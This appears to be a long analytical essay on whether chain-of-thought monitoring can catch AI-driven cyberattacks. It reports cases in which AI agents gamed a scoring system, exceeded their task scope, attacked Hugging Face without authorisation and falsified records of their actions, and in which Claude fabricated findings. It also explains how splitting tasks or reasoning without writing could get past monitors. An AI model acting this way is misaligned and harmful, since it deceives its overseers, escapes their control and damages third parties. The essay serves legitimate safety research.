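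The group had also built part of the plan into software, a framework that tracked each attack, moved it from one phase to the next and handed out technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. A Claude agent given one of these tasks could have written out all its reasoning honestly without mentioning espionage, because it didn't know about any.

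In the forty-decision example, Model B could not cause the harm silently, because it can make only ten dependent decisions without writing. But if an operator cuts the job into five pieces of eight decisions and carries the results of each piece over to the next, Model B can do every piece without writing anything down. The argument from necessity then depends on whether *S*, the number of decisions the model can make without writing, reaches the length of the longest piece, and the operator chooses that length.

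Anthropic's case only partly fits this picture. Claude worked for up to six hours between approvals, long enough for a lot of planning, and it kept track of operations that lasted several days. The framework also used Claude to break attacks into tasks, so at least one instance may have seen more of the attack than the agents that carried out the tasks. The case shows that people can handle the long-range planning in a real attack while a model carries out most of the tasks, but not that those tasks were short enough to do without written reasoning.

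The operators had to stay involved to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. With a more reliable model, the operators could hand over longer tasks, which would let a monitor see more of the plan unless they kept the tasks short on purpose.

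Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, so a pattern across many requests mattered more than any one piece of reasoning. The figures come from Anthropic, which could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude and would have missed any planning the group did elsewhere.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No person planned the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well two models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off their cyber safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly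 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Some of ExploitGym's flaws are probably impossible to exploit, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that were stuck looked for a way to fool the scoring system, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

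Between 11 and 13 July, the AI agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level control over parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents were looking for information and did not try to destroy anything, so they did much less damage than their access allowed.

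The agents planned a great deal. One inherited the notes of another that had the same task, divided the problem of fooling the scorer into several projects, and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents named owners for shared work, announced deadlines and let each other veto risky steps. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the result. METR thought the group had reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have. This is the best real example so far of what the planning premise predicted.

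The break-in itself looks much less planned. The agent that coordinated most of the cheating projects did not lead it. It began when another agent found working login details on the public internet on 10 July. About 30 hours later, an agent was running commands on Hugging Face's systems, and less than 13 hours after that, the group had high-level access to several clusters of machines. Each step depended on the one before, but METR describes no agent that had planned the route beforehand. When an agent posted a discovery, hundreds of others stopped their other work to build on it.

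Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over the whole attack, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). That averages about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents. The real distribution was probably very uneven, but the average suggests many agents trying many things more than a few agents following a long plan. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson, pointing to how many paths such attackers can test and how quickly they replace the ones that fail.

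The agents did not need the attack to reach their goal. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them spent days planning. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had set up no such check, and that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags.

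Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. The loss of so many ordinary participants could explain the drop, so it doesn't show that the attack depended on its coordinators.

OpenAI also compared agents allowed different amounts of reasoning. An agent's chance of joining the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning and the difficulty of its task. This supports the planning premise only weakly, because an agent that works longer also has more time to come across the board.

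### What the agents wrote about their plans

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One explained its decision to carry on with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share with the others. METR looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 44 were at least partly exploring whatever they came across.

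A monitor that searched one agent's chain of thought for the whole plan might have found nothing, because no single agent had the whole plan. Whatever plan existed was spread across more than 70,000 messages and files. But a monitor that simply looked for agents admitting to attacking a company without permission would have found plenty. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and it relies on agents writing such admissions, which they may not have needed to do.

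Staff would also have had to act on the alert. A security tool had already flagged unusual activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The incident provides little evidence about quiet intrusions, where Korbak and colleagues most expected hard reasoning to be needed. METR found that the agents often reasoned about automated security checks, but mainly about whichever one was blocking their next step, and that they rarely reasoned about people noticing them. Hugging Face noticed them and had locked them out by 13 July.

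METR's evidence for large-scale coordination is weaker than its precise numbers suggest. The investigators had records from about 1,300 agents, many of them millions of tokens long, and only six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They worried that its summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents had been. Around 7% of the records also contained small tests in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The investigators checked samples by hand.

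### Harms that need little planning

Most of the AI-assisted attacks that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described in November 2026 were much simpler. The centre had seen a marked rise in such attacks since September, which it attributed largely to freely available hacking frameworks used with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. It found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Compared with people working without such tools, the frameworks were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale.

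*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of these attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. Simple methods can also be used against major targets. Martin mentions reports that one of the frameworks was behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

The total damage from many such attacks is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average loss. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers make 100,000 attempts, 1% succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000. The total is $200 million, and no attempt needed more than a short, standard routine. At the same average loss, it would take a million successful attacks, 1,000 times as many as in this example, to cause $200 billion of damage, the scale that OpenAI calls severe. Simple attacks could reach that scale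 sooner if many victims relied on the same supplier or software, because a single weakness might then expose them all.

In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly attributed the risk to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find and exploit at great scale. He did not think AI had invented new ways to attack. In these cases a person decides to attack, the framework can supply much of the routine, and the model fills in the details.

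A system with high-stakes access can do serious harm without many actions or a long plan. One of the agents inside Hugging Face's systems had a key it could have used to restart or delete running servers. It wrote that using the key would carry huge ethical risks, and as far as METR could tell, it left the servers alone, though it continued the attack. Getting that far had taken days and hundreds of agents, but deleting the servers would have taken only one more step.

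An agent that holds such a key for its daily work starts at that last step, which is one of the exceptions Korbak and colleagues allowed for. Agents can also cause harm without planning to. In early July, the volume of the agents' activity knocked OpenAI's shared internal service offline. That outage was minor, but a similar accident in a system that a hospital relies on could be serious, and a monitor would find no intention to cause it in any agent's reasoning.

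### How far ordinary security goes

Defenders of the planning premise can reply that such harms are the easiest to prevent. The NCSC said that good security practice would stop nearly everything it had seen, and that these attacks were noisy and so easy to detect. OpenAI also concluded after the Hugging Face incident that restricting access, separating systems and requiring strong authentication "remain as vital as ever." For harms that take one step, a company can require a person's approval before an agent deletes anything important, and keep backups where the agent can't reach them. The spies in Anthropic's case likewise made Claude wait for permission at the riskiest points.

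This reply fits well with the argument from necessity. Each obstacle a defender adds tends to raise *D*, the number of decisions the harm requires, and once *D* exceeds *S* the model has to put some of its plan into text again. Ordinary security can therefore make monitoring more useful, as well as stopping simple attacks outright. The obstacles hinder any attacker, but they help monitoring only when somebody monitors the model.

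Attacks often succeed because nobody has taken the steps that would have prevented them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses, and that AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure were likely within two years. A forgotten password or unprotected system might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the NCSC says an attacker can now find it in minutes. The centre also warned that the attacks may not stay easy to detect if people build future frameworks for stealth.

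Better basic security would have slowed the Hugging Face attack but might not have stopped it. The agents benefited from ordinary lapses, such as login details left in public, but they also found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to keep them off the internet, for which no fix was available. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls, on the assumption that any one of them may fail. This is still ordinary security, but more demanding than what most organisations have.

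The standard is also rising. On 1 December, after the Astra models had solved the Zero Energy range, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Many organisations probably can't install fixes that quickly, particularly where an update might interrupt a service people depend on.

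Limits on access make AI agents less useful. OpenAI's test agents could reach the shared service because they needed it to install software for their tasks, and they escaped through it. A company loses little by stopping an agent from deleting backups, but an agent that looks after the company's servers can't do its job without the power to restart them.

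## How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down

How much ordinary security helps monitoring depends on *S*, the number of dependent decisions a model can make without a chain of thought. A model's design limits *S*, and researchers have to test how close the model gets to that limit. In June 2026, the trend in those tests suggested that by 2028 models would be able to do about seven minutes' worth of human thinking without a chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra had probably passed that level by September.

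### Serial depth

A Transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one layer at a time. Each layer can also use the output of the layer below for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the last. It is different from the total amount of work. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but a large team could finish in ten rounds by adding pairs at the same time. Following a trail of 1,000 clues, each of which gives the location of the next, takes 1,000 rounds however large the team is. A Transformer can do an enormous number of computations at the same time, but relatively few in sequence.

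If each layer counts as one step, a model with 60 layers that answers immediately can carry out at most 60 dependent steps in a row. This is a simplification, because a real layer contains several dependent operations. A longer prompt doesn't raise the limit. Inside the model, results pass only from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, so even with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, a chain of steps reaches the last layer after at most 60.

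A model can exceed this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes is processed again from the bottom layer. If a 60-layer model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, the longest possible chain is 60 × 10,001, or 600,060 dependent steps. In general, a model with *L* layers that writes *N* tokens first can take up to *L*(*N* + 1) dependent steps.

Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as the model's working memory and cite a theorem to support their claim that it makes a Transformer strictly more powerful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved the theorem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* by comparing Transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. A Transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems that circuits of fixed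 depth and moderate size can solve. Such circuits can't determine, for example, whether a long string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. But if the Transformer can write *T* tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can, and the lists of numbers inside it need to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly, the model writes down the output of one gate at a time and reads earlier outputs back as needed.

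The theorem keeps the number of layers fixed while the problem grows without limit, so it guarantees that a 60-layer model has too few layers for some sufficiently long problems. It can't show whether breaking into a company's network is one of them. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

The relevant quantity for monitoring is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, a March 2026 paper, gives an algorithm for calculating upper bounds on it. The paper recommends aiming for systems with high overall serial depth, so that they can reason well, but low opaque serial depth, so that people can follow the reasoning.

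These calculations depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary language model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, with DiffusionGemma, which drafts a block of text and refines it over repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. Counted in operations much smaller than a layer, the ordinary model's opaque depth is at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma's is at most 23,571, about 1.1 times as high, if people can read what it carries from one pass to the next, and at most 608,016, almost 29 times as high, if they can't.

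In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a standard for deciding what counts toward opaque serial depth, a measure of how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Anyone who knows a model's architecture, training recipe and planned use could apply the standard before training begins. Across open-weight models, opaque serial depth rises mostly with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

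Slow growth in depth is only partly reassuring, because depth limits how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and a model may use little of that capacity. Training could teach a 60-layer model to use its 60 steps much better without adding any. The measure that Sheffield and colleagues propose would not detect that improvement, because they designed it to stay the same under ordinary later training, including reinforcement learning. They recommend using it alongside direct tests.

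### Repeated layers and the design of GPT-6 Astra

A developer can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down by running the same layers more than once for each token, which adds depth without adding weights. This design is called a looped Transformer or recurrent depth. The result of each pass returns to the start of the loop as a list of numbers, and the model revises it before producing a token. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes a 2025 Google paper that found that *k* layers repeated *L* times can come close to an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks.

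A more radical design would feed the model's internal results back into it for any number of steps without turning them into words. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that such models might not need to verbalize any of their thoughts. The table shows the difference for a 60-layer model.

| Design | Longest unwritten chain | Longest chain after 10,000 written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 60 layers | 60 | 600,060 |
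| The same layers, run twice per token | 120 | 1,200,120 |
| Internal results fed back 10,000 times before the answer | 600,060 | Not needed |

Looping a few times multiplies the limit on unwritten reasoning by a small number. The design in the last row removes that limit, which was the reason to expect long reasoning to appear in text.

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) describes experts' reactions in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because competitors might copy the technique and take it further.

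OpenAI's researchers responded that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, added that its most advanced models, including Astra, had at most about twice the depth of GPT-4, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI has not described the design, though Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. By the autumn, the company still had not "categorically confirmed" the report, according to Davies and Bearman (2026) in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They also wrote that no leading model was confirmed to use a design that reasons in internal states without text.

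If Pachocki's limit is right, looping adds little depth compared with writing. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice can take 120 dependent steps before answering, and an ordinary 60-layer model can take as many by writing one token first. Counting steps understates the value of looping, though, because a loop passes on the whole list of numbers, while a token passes on only one choice from a fixed vocabulary, which is less than 18 bits of information if there are 200,000 possible tokens.

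Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, rejected the idea that looping explains Astra's shorter chains of thought. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of the article, summarises the alternative explanation that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was harder to interpret.

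OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control rose together with the model's ability to work without written reasoning, and that it increased during reinforcement learning. That suggests training had a large part in both, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause. If looping is responsible, outsiders could watch for the problem by asking developers about their architectures. That wouldn't be enough if training is responsible, because a developer could then cause the same problem with an ordinary Transformer.

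### Timing answers given at once

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, developed a direct way to measure unwritten reasoning. Greenblatt had models answer competition mathematics problems immediately, then compared their success with the time people need to solve the problems. The result is a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time without a chain of thought.

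*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, ext(ends) this to 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. The larger team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, using prompts and restrictions on output format to stop them from reasoning before they answered. The main trend uses only questions with very short answers, because a model could reason within a long answer.

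To fit a horizon, the researchers needed to know how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. They had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. As a second measure, they gave OpenAI's older reasoning model o3-mini each question eight times and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt.

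| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Doubling time | Forecast for 2028 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | About 7 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| o3-mini reasoning tokens | About 1,500 | 437 days | About 3,700 | About 12,000 |

The estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days for the first doubling time and an interval of under a minute to about an hour for GPT-5.5's horizon. The growth itself seems more certain, since the trend changed little when the team dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times.

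Ward and colleagues thought three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but doubted it was enough for complex long-term reasoning about gaining power. They treated their figures as a lower bound, partly because reasoning models are not used to answering without reasoning.

On software tasks with a chain of thought, horizons had been doubling every 182 days, about twice as fast as without one. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the later progress came from written reasoning. In the forty-decision example, *T* was growing faster than *S*. The range of harms that models could cause only with written reasoning was therefore widening, which was encouraging at the time for anyone relying on monitors.

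### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI measured a no-CoT horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on competition mathematics, almost nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems or their solutions in training.

OpenAI saw a similar change in its own tests. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and couldn't write out its working. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off completely.

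In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reran 37 of the 43 benchmarks on Astra, covering about 29,000 questions. These are some of the scores.

| Task, answered without reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a request into a computer command | 77% | 85% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
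| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Some of the largest gains came on tasks that need serial reasoning. The lookup task comes close to a direct count of dependent steps, because each lookup needs the result of the one before. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups. Those ten lookups aren't equivalent to the ten decisions that Model B could make without writing in the forty-decision example, because a lookup is much simpler than deciding what to do next in an unfamiliar network.

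The rerun isn't a perfectly fair comparison because it used a new instruction that helped Astra answer without reasoning and allowed one attempt per question instead of eight. The researchers didn't think either change mattered much. Astra may also have seen test questions in training, though memory seems an unlikely explanation for gains on so many kinds of task.

It was difficult to turn the scores into a single horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the collection had few long tasks to show where Astra would start to fail. The estimated horizon depends heavily on how the researchers dealt with this.

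| Basis of the estimate | Astra's no-CoT horizon |
|---|---|
| UK AISI's mathematics problems | 30.9 minutes |
| The rerun's mathematics problems | 15.2 minutes |
| All 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks of long tasks that Astra always fails | 18.7 minutes |
| Short-answer benchmarks, without those on which Astra's score barely varies | 9.2 minutes |

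The researchers put the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They included the imaginary benchmarks because they thought it implausible that Astra could do tasks that take many hours without writing down its reasoning, and because Astra already did badly on some short puzzles. A reader objected that nothing in the data supports the assumption. The researchers agreed that their method was "not super principled" and that the real solution is to build longer tests.

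The fitted curve gives some reason to side with the reader. It predicts that the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With the imaginary failures included, *h* is 18.7 minutes and *b* is 0.554. The curve then predicts 26% success on two-hour tasks, even though the researchers had assumed complete failure on the imaginary benchmark of that length. At the other end, it predicts 80% success only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half. Astra's unwritten ability doesn't end at a particular length. It fades slowly as tasks get longer and varies enormously between kinds of task. On individual benchmarks where the researchers could fit a horizon, the typical figure ranged from 15 seconds for one type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for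 a test of spotting sabotage in records of an agent's actions.

No single estimate for Astra is very reliable, but most of them suggest a large jump. At one doubling every 373 days, going from GPT-5.5's three minutes to 18.7 minutes should have taken about 2.7 years, and even reaching eight minutes almost a year and a half. The data behind the trend ended in April 2026, about five months before the tests on Astra.

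We found no public no-CoT horizon for GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model that solved the Zero Energy range fastest. There is still a limit to how much Astra can reason without writing it down, because OpenAI has a set of mathematics problems for which the model needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. Google DeepMind has described its newest leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, according to Davies and Bearman, though the company also said the model's chain of thought remains legible and informative.

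Text that contains no reasoning can also help a model. When the researchers added meaningless counting from 1 up to 500 to the prompts for the mathematics problems, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. This fits the account of serial depth, because the extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel without lengthening the longest chain. Counting made no difference on several other tasks, and it lowered the score on a set of numerical questions about strategic deception. Still, the mathematics result suggests that horizons measured with short prompts may be too low for an agent whose prompt already contains a long record of its work.

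### Comparing minutes with hours of attack

An expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. That is about 39 times the institute's figure for Astra and 400 times GPT-5.5's horizon. These ratios don't show that a model has to write down most of the planning for such an attack, because the expert's time and the models' figures measure different things.

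The minutes come mostly from mathematics problems and puzzles, and Astra's results show that a horizon on one kind of task is a poor predictor of the horizon on another. The collection includes a few tests on writing computer commands, but each covers only a single command or a short answer. GPT-5.5 scored at least 77% on all of them, so they can't show how long an attack either model could plan. The 20 hours are expert time, which includes a lot of work other than planning.

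Even if both figures measured pure thought, dividing one by the other would assume that the attack is a single problem solved in one go. A no-CoT test gives the model a question and takes its first answer. In an attack, the model's commands and their results stay in the record, so the model can reread much of what it would otherwise have to remember. Similarly, a person who chalks the passages they have tried can get through a maze without holding the route in their head, even if it takes hours.

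Whether a model can carry out an attack without written reasoning depends on the longest stretch of reasoning that it can't break up by acting and looking at the result, not on the total. Suppose an attack divides into stretches of *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub>, …, *d*<sub>*m*</sub> dependent decisions, with useful information coming back from the network after each stretch. The model can do the whole attack without written reasoning if the largest of these numbers is no more than *S*, the number of dependent decisions it can make without writing. Forty decisions may or may not be too many for Model B, which can make ten without writing, depending on whether any stretch needs more than ten.

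| How the forty decisions fall | Longest stretch | Model B without writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stretches of four | 4 | Can finish |
| Five stretches of eight | 8 | Can finish |
| One stretch of 28 and three of four | 28 | Has to write |

In the 2025 espionage campaign, people and their software divided the work into smaller tasks. Here the network's responses divide the work, without anyone having to arrange it.

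The Last Ones averages less than 40 minutes of expert time per step, which is close to UK AISI's figure for Astra. Some steps may take much longer than the average, and one step in the institute's count may contain many commands and results, so this comparison doesn't show that Astra could complete the range without writing down its reasoning. But it is fairer than the comparison with 20 hours, and it gives much less reason to be confident that Astra couldn't.

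Some evidence suggests that models can complete long tasks in short steps. The newest models did very well on the many-turn tasks added to the 43 benchmarks, without reasoning between commands. OpenAI also saw some test intrusions succeed with no written reasoning.

Whether a model can finish a long attack also depends on whether it can retry failed steps. If an attack had 32 steps, each at the model's horizon, where it succeeds half the time, a model with one try per step would finish about once in four billion attempts. If it could see when a step had failed and try again, and the tries were independent, it would need only about 64 tries in total. On The Last Ones, setting off alerts carried no penalty, so the model lost little by retrying. On a network with an alert security team, each failure might end the attack. The model would then need to be right nearly every time, and Astra's 80%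 horizon is about a minute and a half by the curve that includes the imaginary failures. Even with 80% success per step, it would have less than a one in a thousand chance of completing 32 steps without a mistake.

This makes the argument from necessity stronger for stealthy harms than for noisy ones. An intruder who has to avoid detection can't learn by trial and error which actions raise an alarm, because it finds out only after raising one. It has to think further ahead before each move, which makes the unbroken stretches longer. It also gets fewer retries, so each stretch has to be well within the model's ability. Nobody has published a measurement of how long these stretches are in a stealthy intrusion or in the theft of a model's weights.

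Readers of the rerun disagreed about how much Astra's horizon matters. One thought even four minutes was more than enough for a model to consider whether it wanted to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help it find out how. This reader also thought the model could repeat such reasoning any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour was too short for real long-term planning or self-exfiltration, as long as AI companies were reasonably competent at monitoring.

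A model can repeat its unwritten reasoning on every turn, but the repetitions don't simply add up. The internal results from one turn remain available later, but only to higher layers. In a 60-layer model, a plan that reached layer 40 on the first turn has only 20 layers left, however many turns follow. To develop the plan further, the model has to write something that carries it forward, or work it out again from the record each time. A model that can think for half an hour at every turn therefore can't think for ten hours over twenty turns unless its commands and their results preserve enough of its reasoning to build on. In an attack they often will, and then, as OpenAI points out, a monitor can effectively judge only the model's actions.

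The evidence does not include a test of a whole attack with written reasoning turned off. UK AISI did not complete the monitorability tests in which Astra acts as an agent. Testers could take recordings of successful range runs, pause them at every turn, ask the model for its next action without a chain of thought, and check whether the attack could still continue from there. The turns where the model regularly failed without written reasoning, but succeeded with it, would show where it had to write. If there were no such turns, Astra would be like Model C for that range, able to complete the attack without writing down any of its plan.

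## Whether necessary reasoning reveals the plan

Even if a severe attack forces a model to write out its reasoning, overseers still have to recognise the attack in what the model writes. Davies and Bearman distinguish three separate conditions. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and the text must match the computation the model actually performed. The Transformer architecture bears only on the first condition.

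### The case that it does

Early evidence on the last of these links was discouraging. In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave models questions with a hint that pointed to an answer, then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint when a model used it. Often it didn't, and omissions seemed more common on harder questions. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were also longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

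Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind answered this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025), arguing that a chain of thought can play two roles. It can be a rationalization, which the model writes after settling on an answer and which need not give the true reason. Or it can be part of the computation, when the model can't reach the answer without intermediate steps. The model then has to write those steps down, where a reader can see them. A model needs no intermediate steps to use a hint that states the answer, so the earlier experiments had mostly tested rationalization.

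*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) describes the experiment behind this argument and repeats it on more models. The original experiment gave Google's Gemini models difficult science questions with one of two kinds of hint. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in the data surrounding the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to work out the wrong answer. The models often followed simple hints and frequently concealed doing so. Complex hints hardly increased how often the models gave the hinted answer compared with no hint, and when the models did follow one, they often wrote out the working.

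Dhoot and colleagues found much the same pattern in eleven models from six families. GPT-5.5 silently followed simple hints 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain, but complex hints only 5 points more often. But much of the drop in silent following may have occurred because models ignored the complex hints and so had nothing to disclose. The experiment can't show whether they were unable to work out the hints or could have used them but didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 is better evidence for the argument, because it kept following complex hints and disclosed this almost every time.

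METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from August 2025, avoided this difficulty by prompting models to use the clues. METR chose mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without a chain of thought, METR found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps.

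That result depends on a lenient standard. A chain of thought passed if it showed the main steps, even if it gave a false account of where they came from. In METR's hypothetical example, the chain of thought attributes part of the calculation to a dream. When METR checked only whether the chain of thought disclosed using the clue, disclosure was unreliable even for complex clues. A reader could therefore nearly always see the calculation, but often could not tell why the model was doing it.

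The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, turned findings like these into general guidance. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) advises that chain-of-thought monitoring works best against harms that require complex reasoning and "will fail to catch harms that can occur without complex reasoning."

The second statement is too strong, because models often write down things they don't need to. Dhoot and colleagues tested five types of complex hint, some of which certain models could work out without writing. The rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it was at most 30% for every model and hint type. But writing down unneeded reasoning is a propensity, which can fade. The first statement has a less obvious problem, because a harm may require complex reasoning that is mostly about something other than the harm.

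Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that whenever a model succeeds at a misaligned action that requires reasoning, overseers need its chain of thought to contain the incriminating part in a form they can read. The researchers scored five reasoning models on their correct answers to hard exam questions and puzzles. The models averaged at least 97% for legibility and at least 95% for coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer.

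These scores are high, but even a chain of thought with perfect coverage can omit something that influenced the model. For example, a diagnosis might follow completely from the laboratory results in the chain of thought, even if the deciding factor was the patient's sex, which the model didn't mention.

### Levels of necessity

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found cases of this kind. They argue that dividing chains of thought into necessary and unnecessary is too coarse, because a model may need to write to finish a task without needing to write about what the overseer is looking for. They propose four levels instead, and illustrate them with a model that diagnoses patients and an overseer who wants to know whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

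| Level | What the model needs its chain of thought for | The diagnosis example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model can make the diagnosis immediately |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert laboratory values in writing, but can then take age into account in a single step |
| 2 | Processing the thing the overseer is looking for | Age subtly biases the written reasoning, though no step is specifically about age |
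| 3.*m* | At least *m* consecutive steps mainly about that thing | The model has to work through the implications of the patient's age |

A step here is one run of the model, which produces one token. Each level also meets the conditions of the levels above it in the table.

To rule out rationalization, Bürger and colleagues needed tasks that models couldn't do without a chain of thought. They chose two medical datasets and one in which the model guesses an Olympic athlete's sport. They counted a chain of thought as necessary only if the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1% when it had to answer immediately. They tested the open-weight models Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Gemma-4-31B, and found failures in all four.

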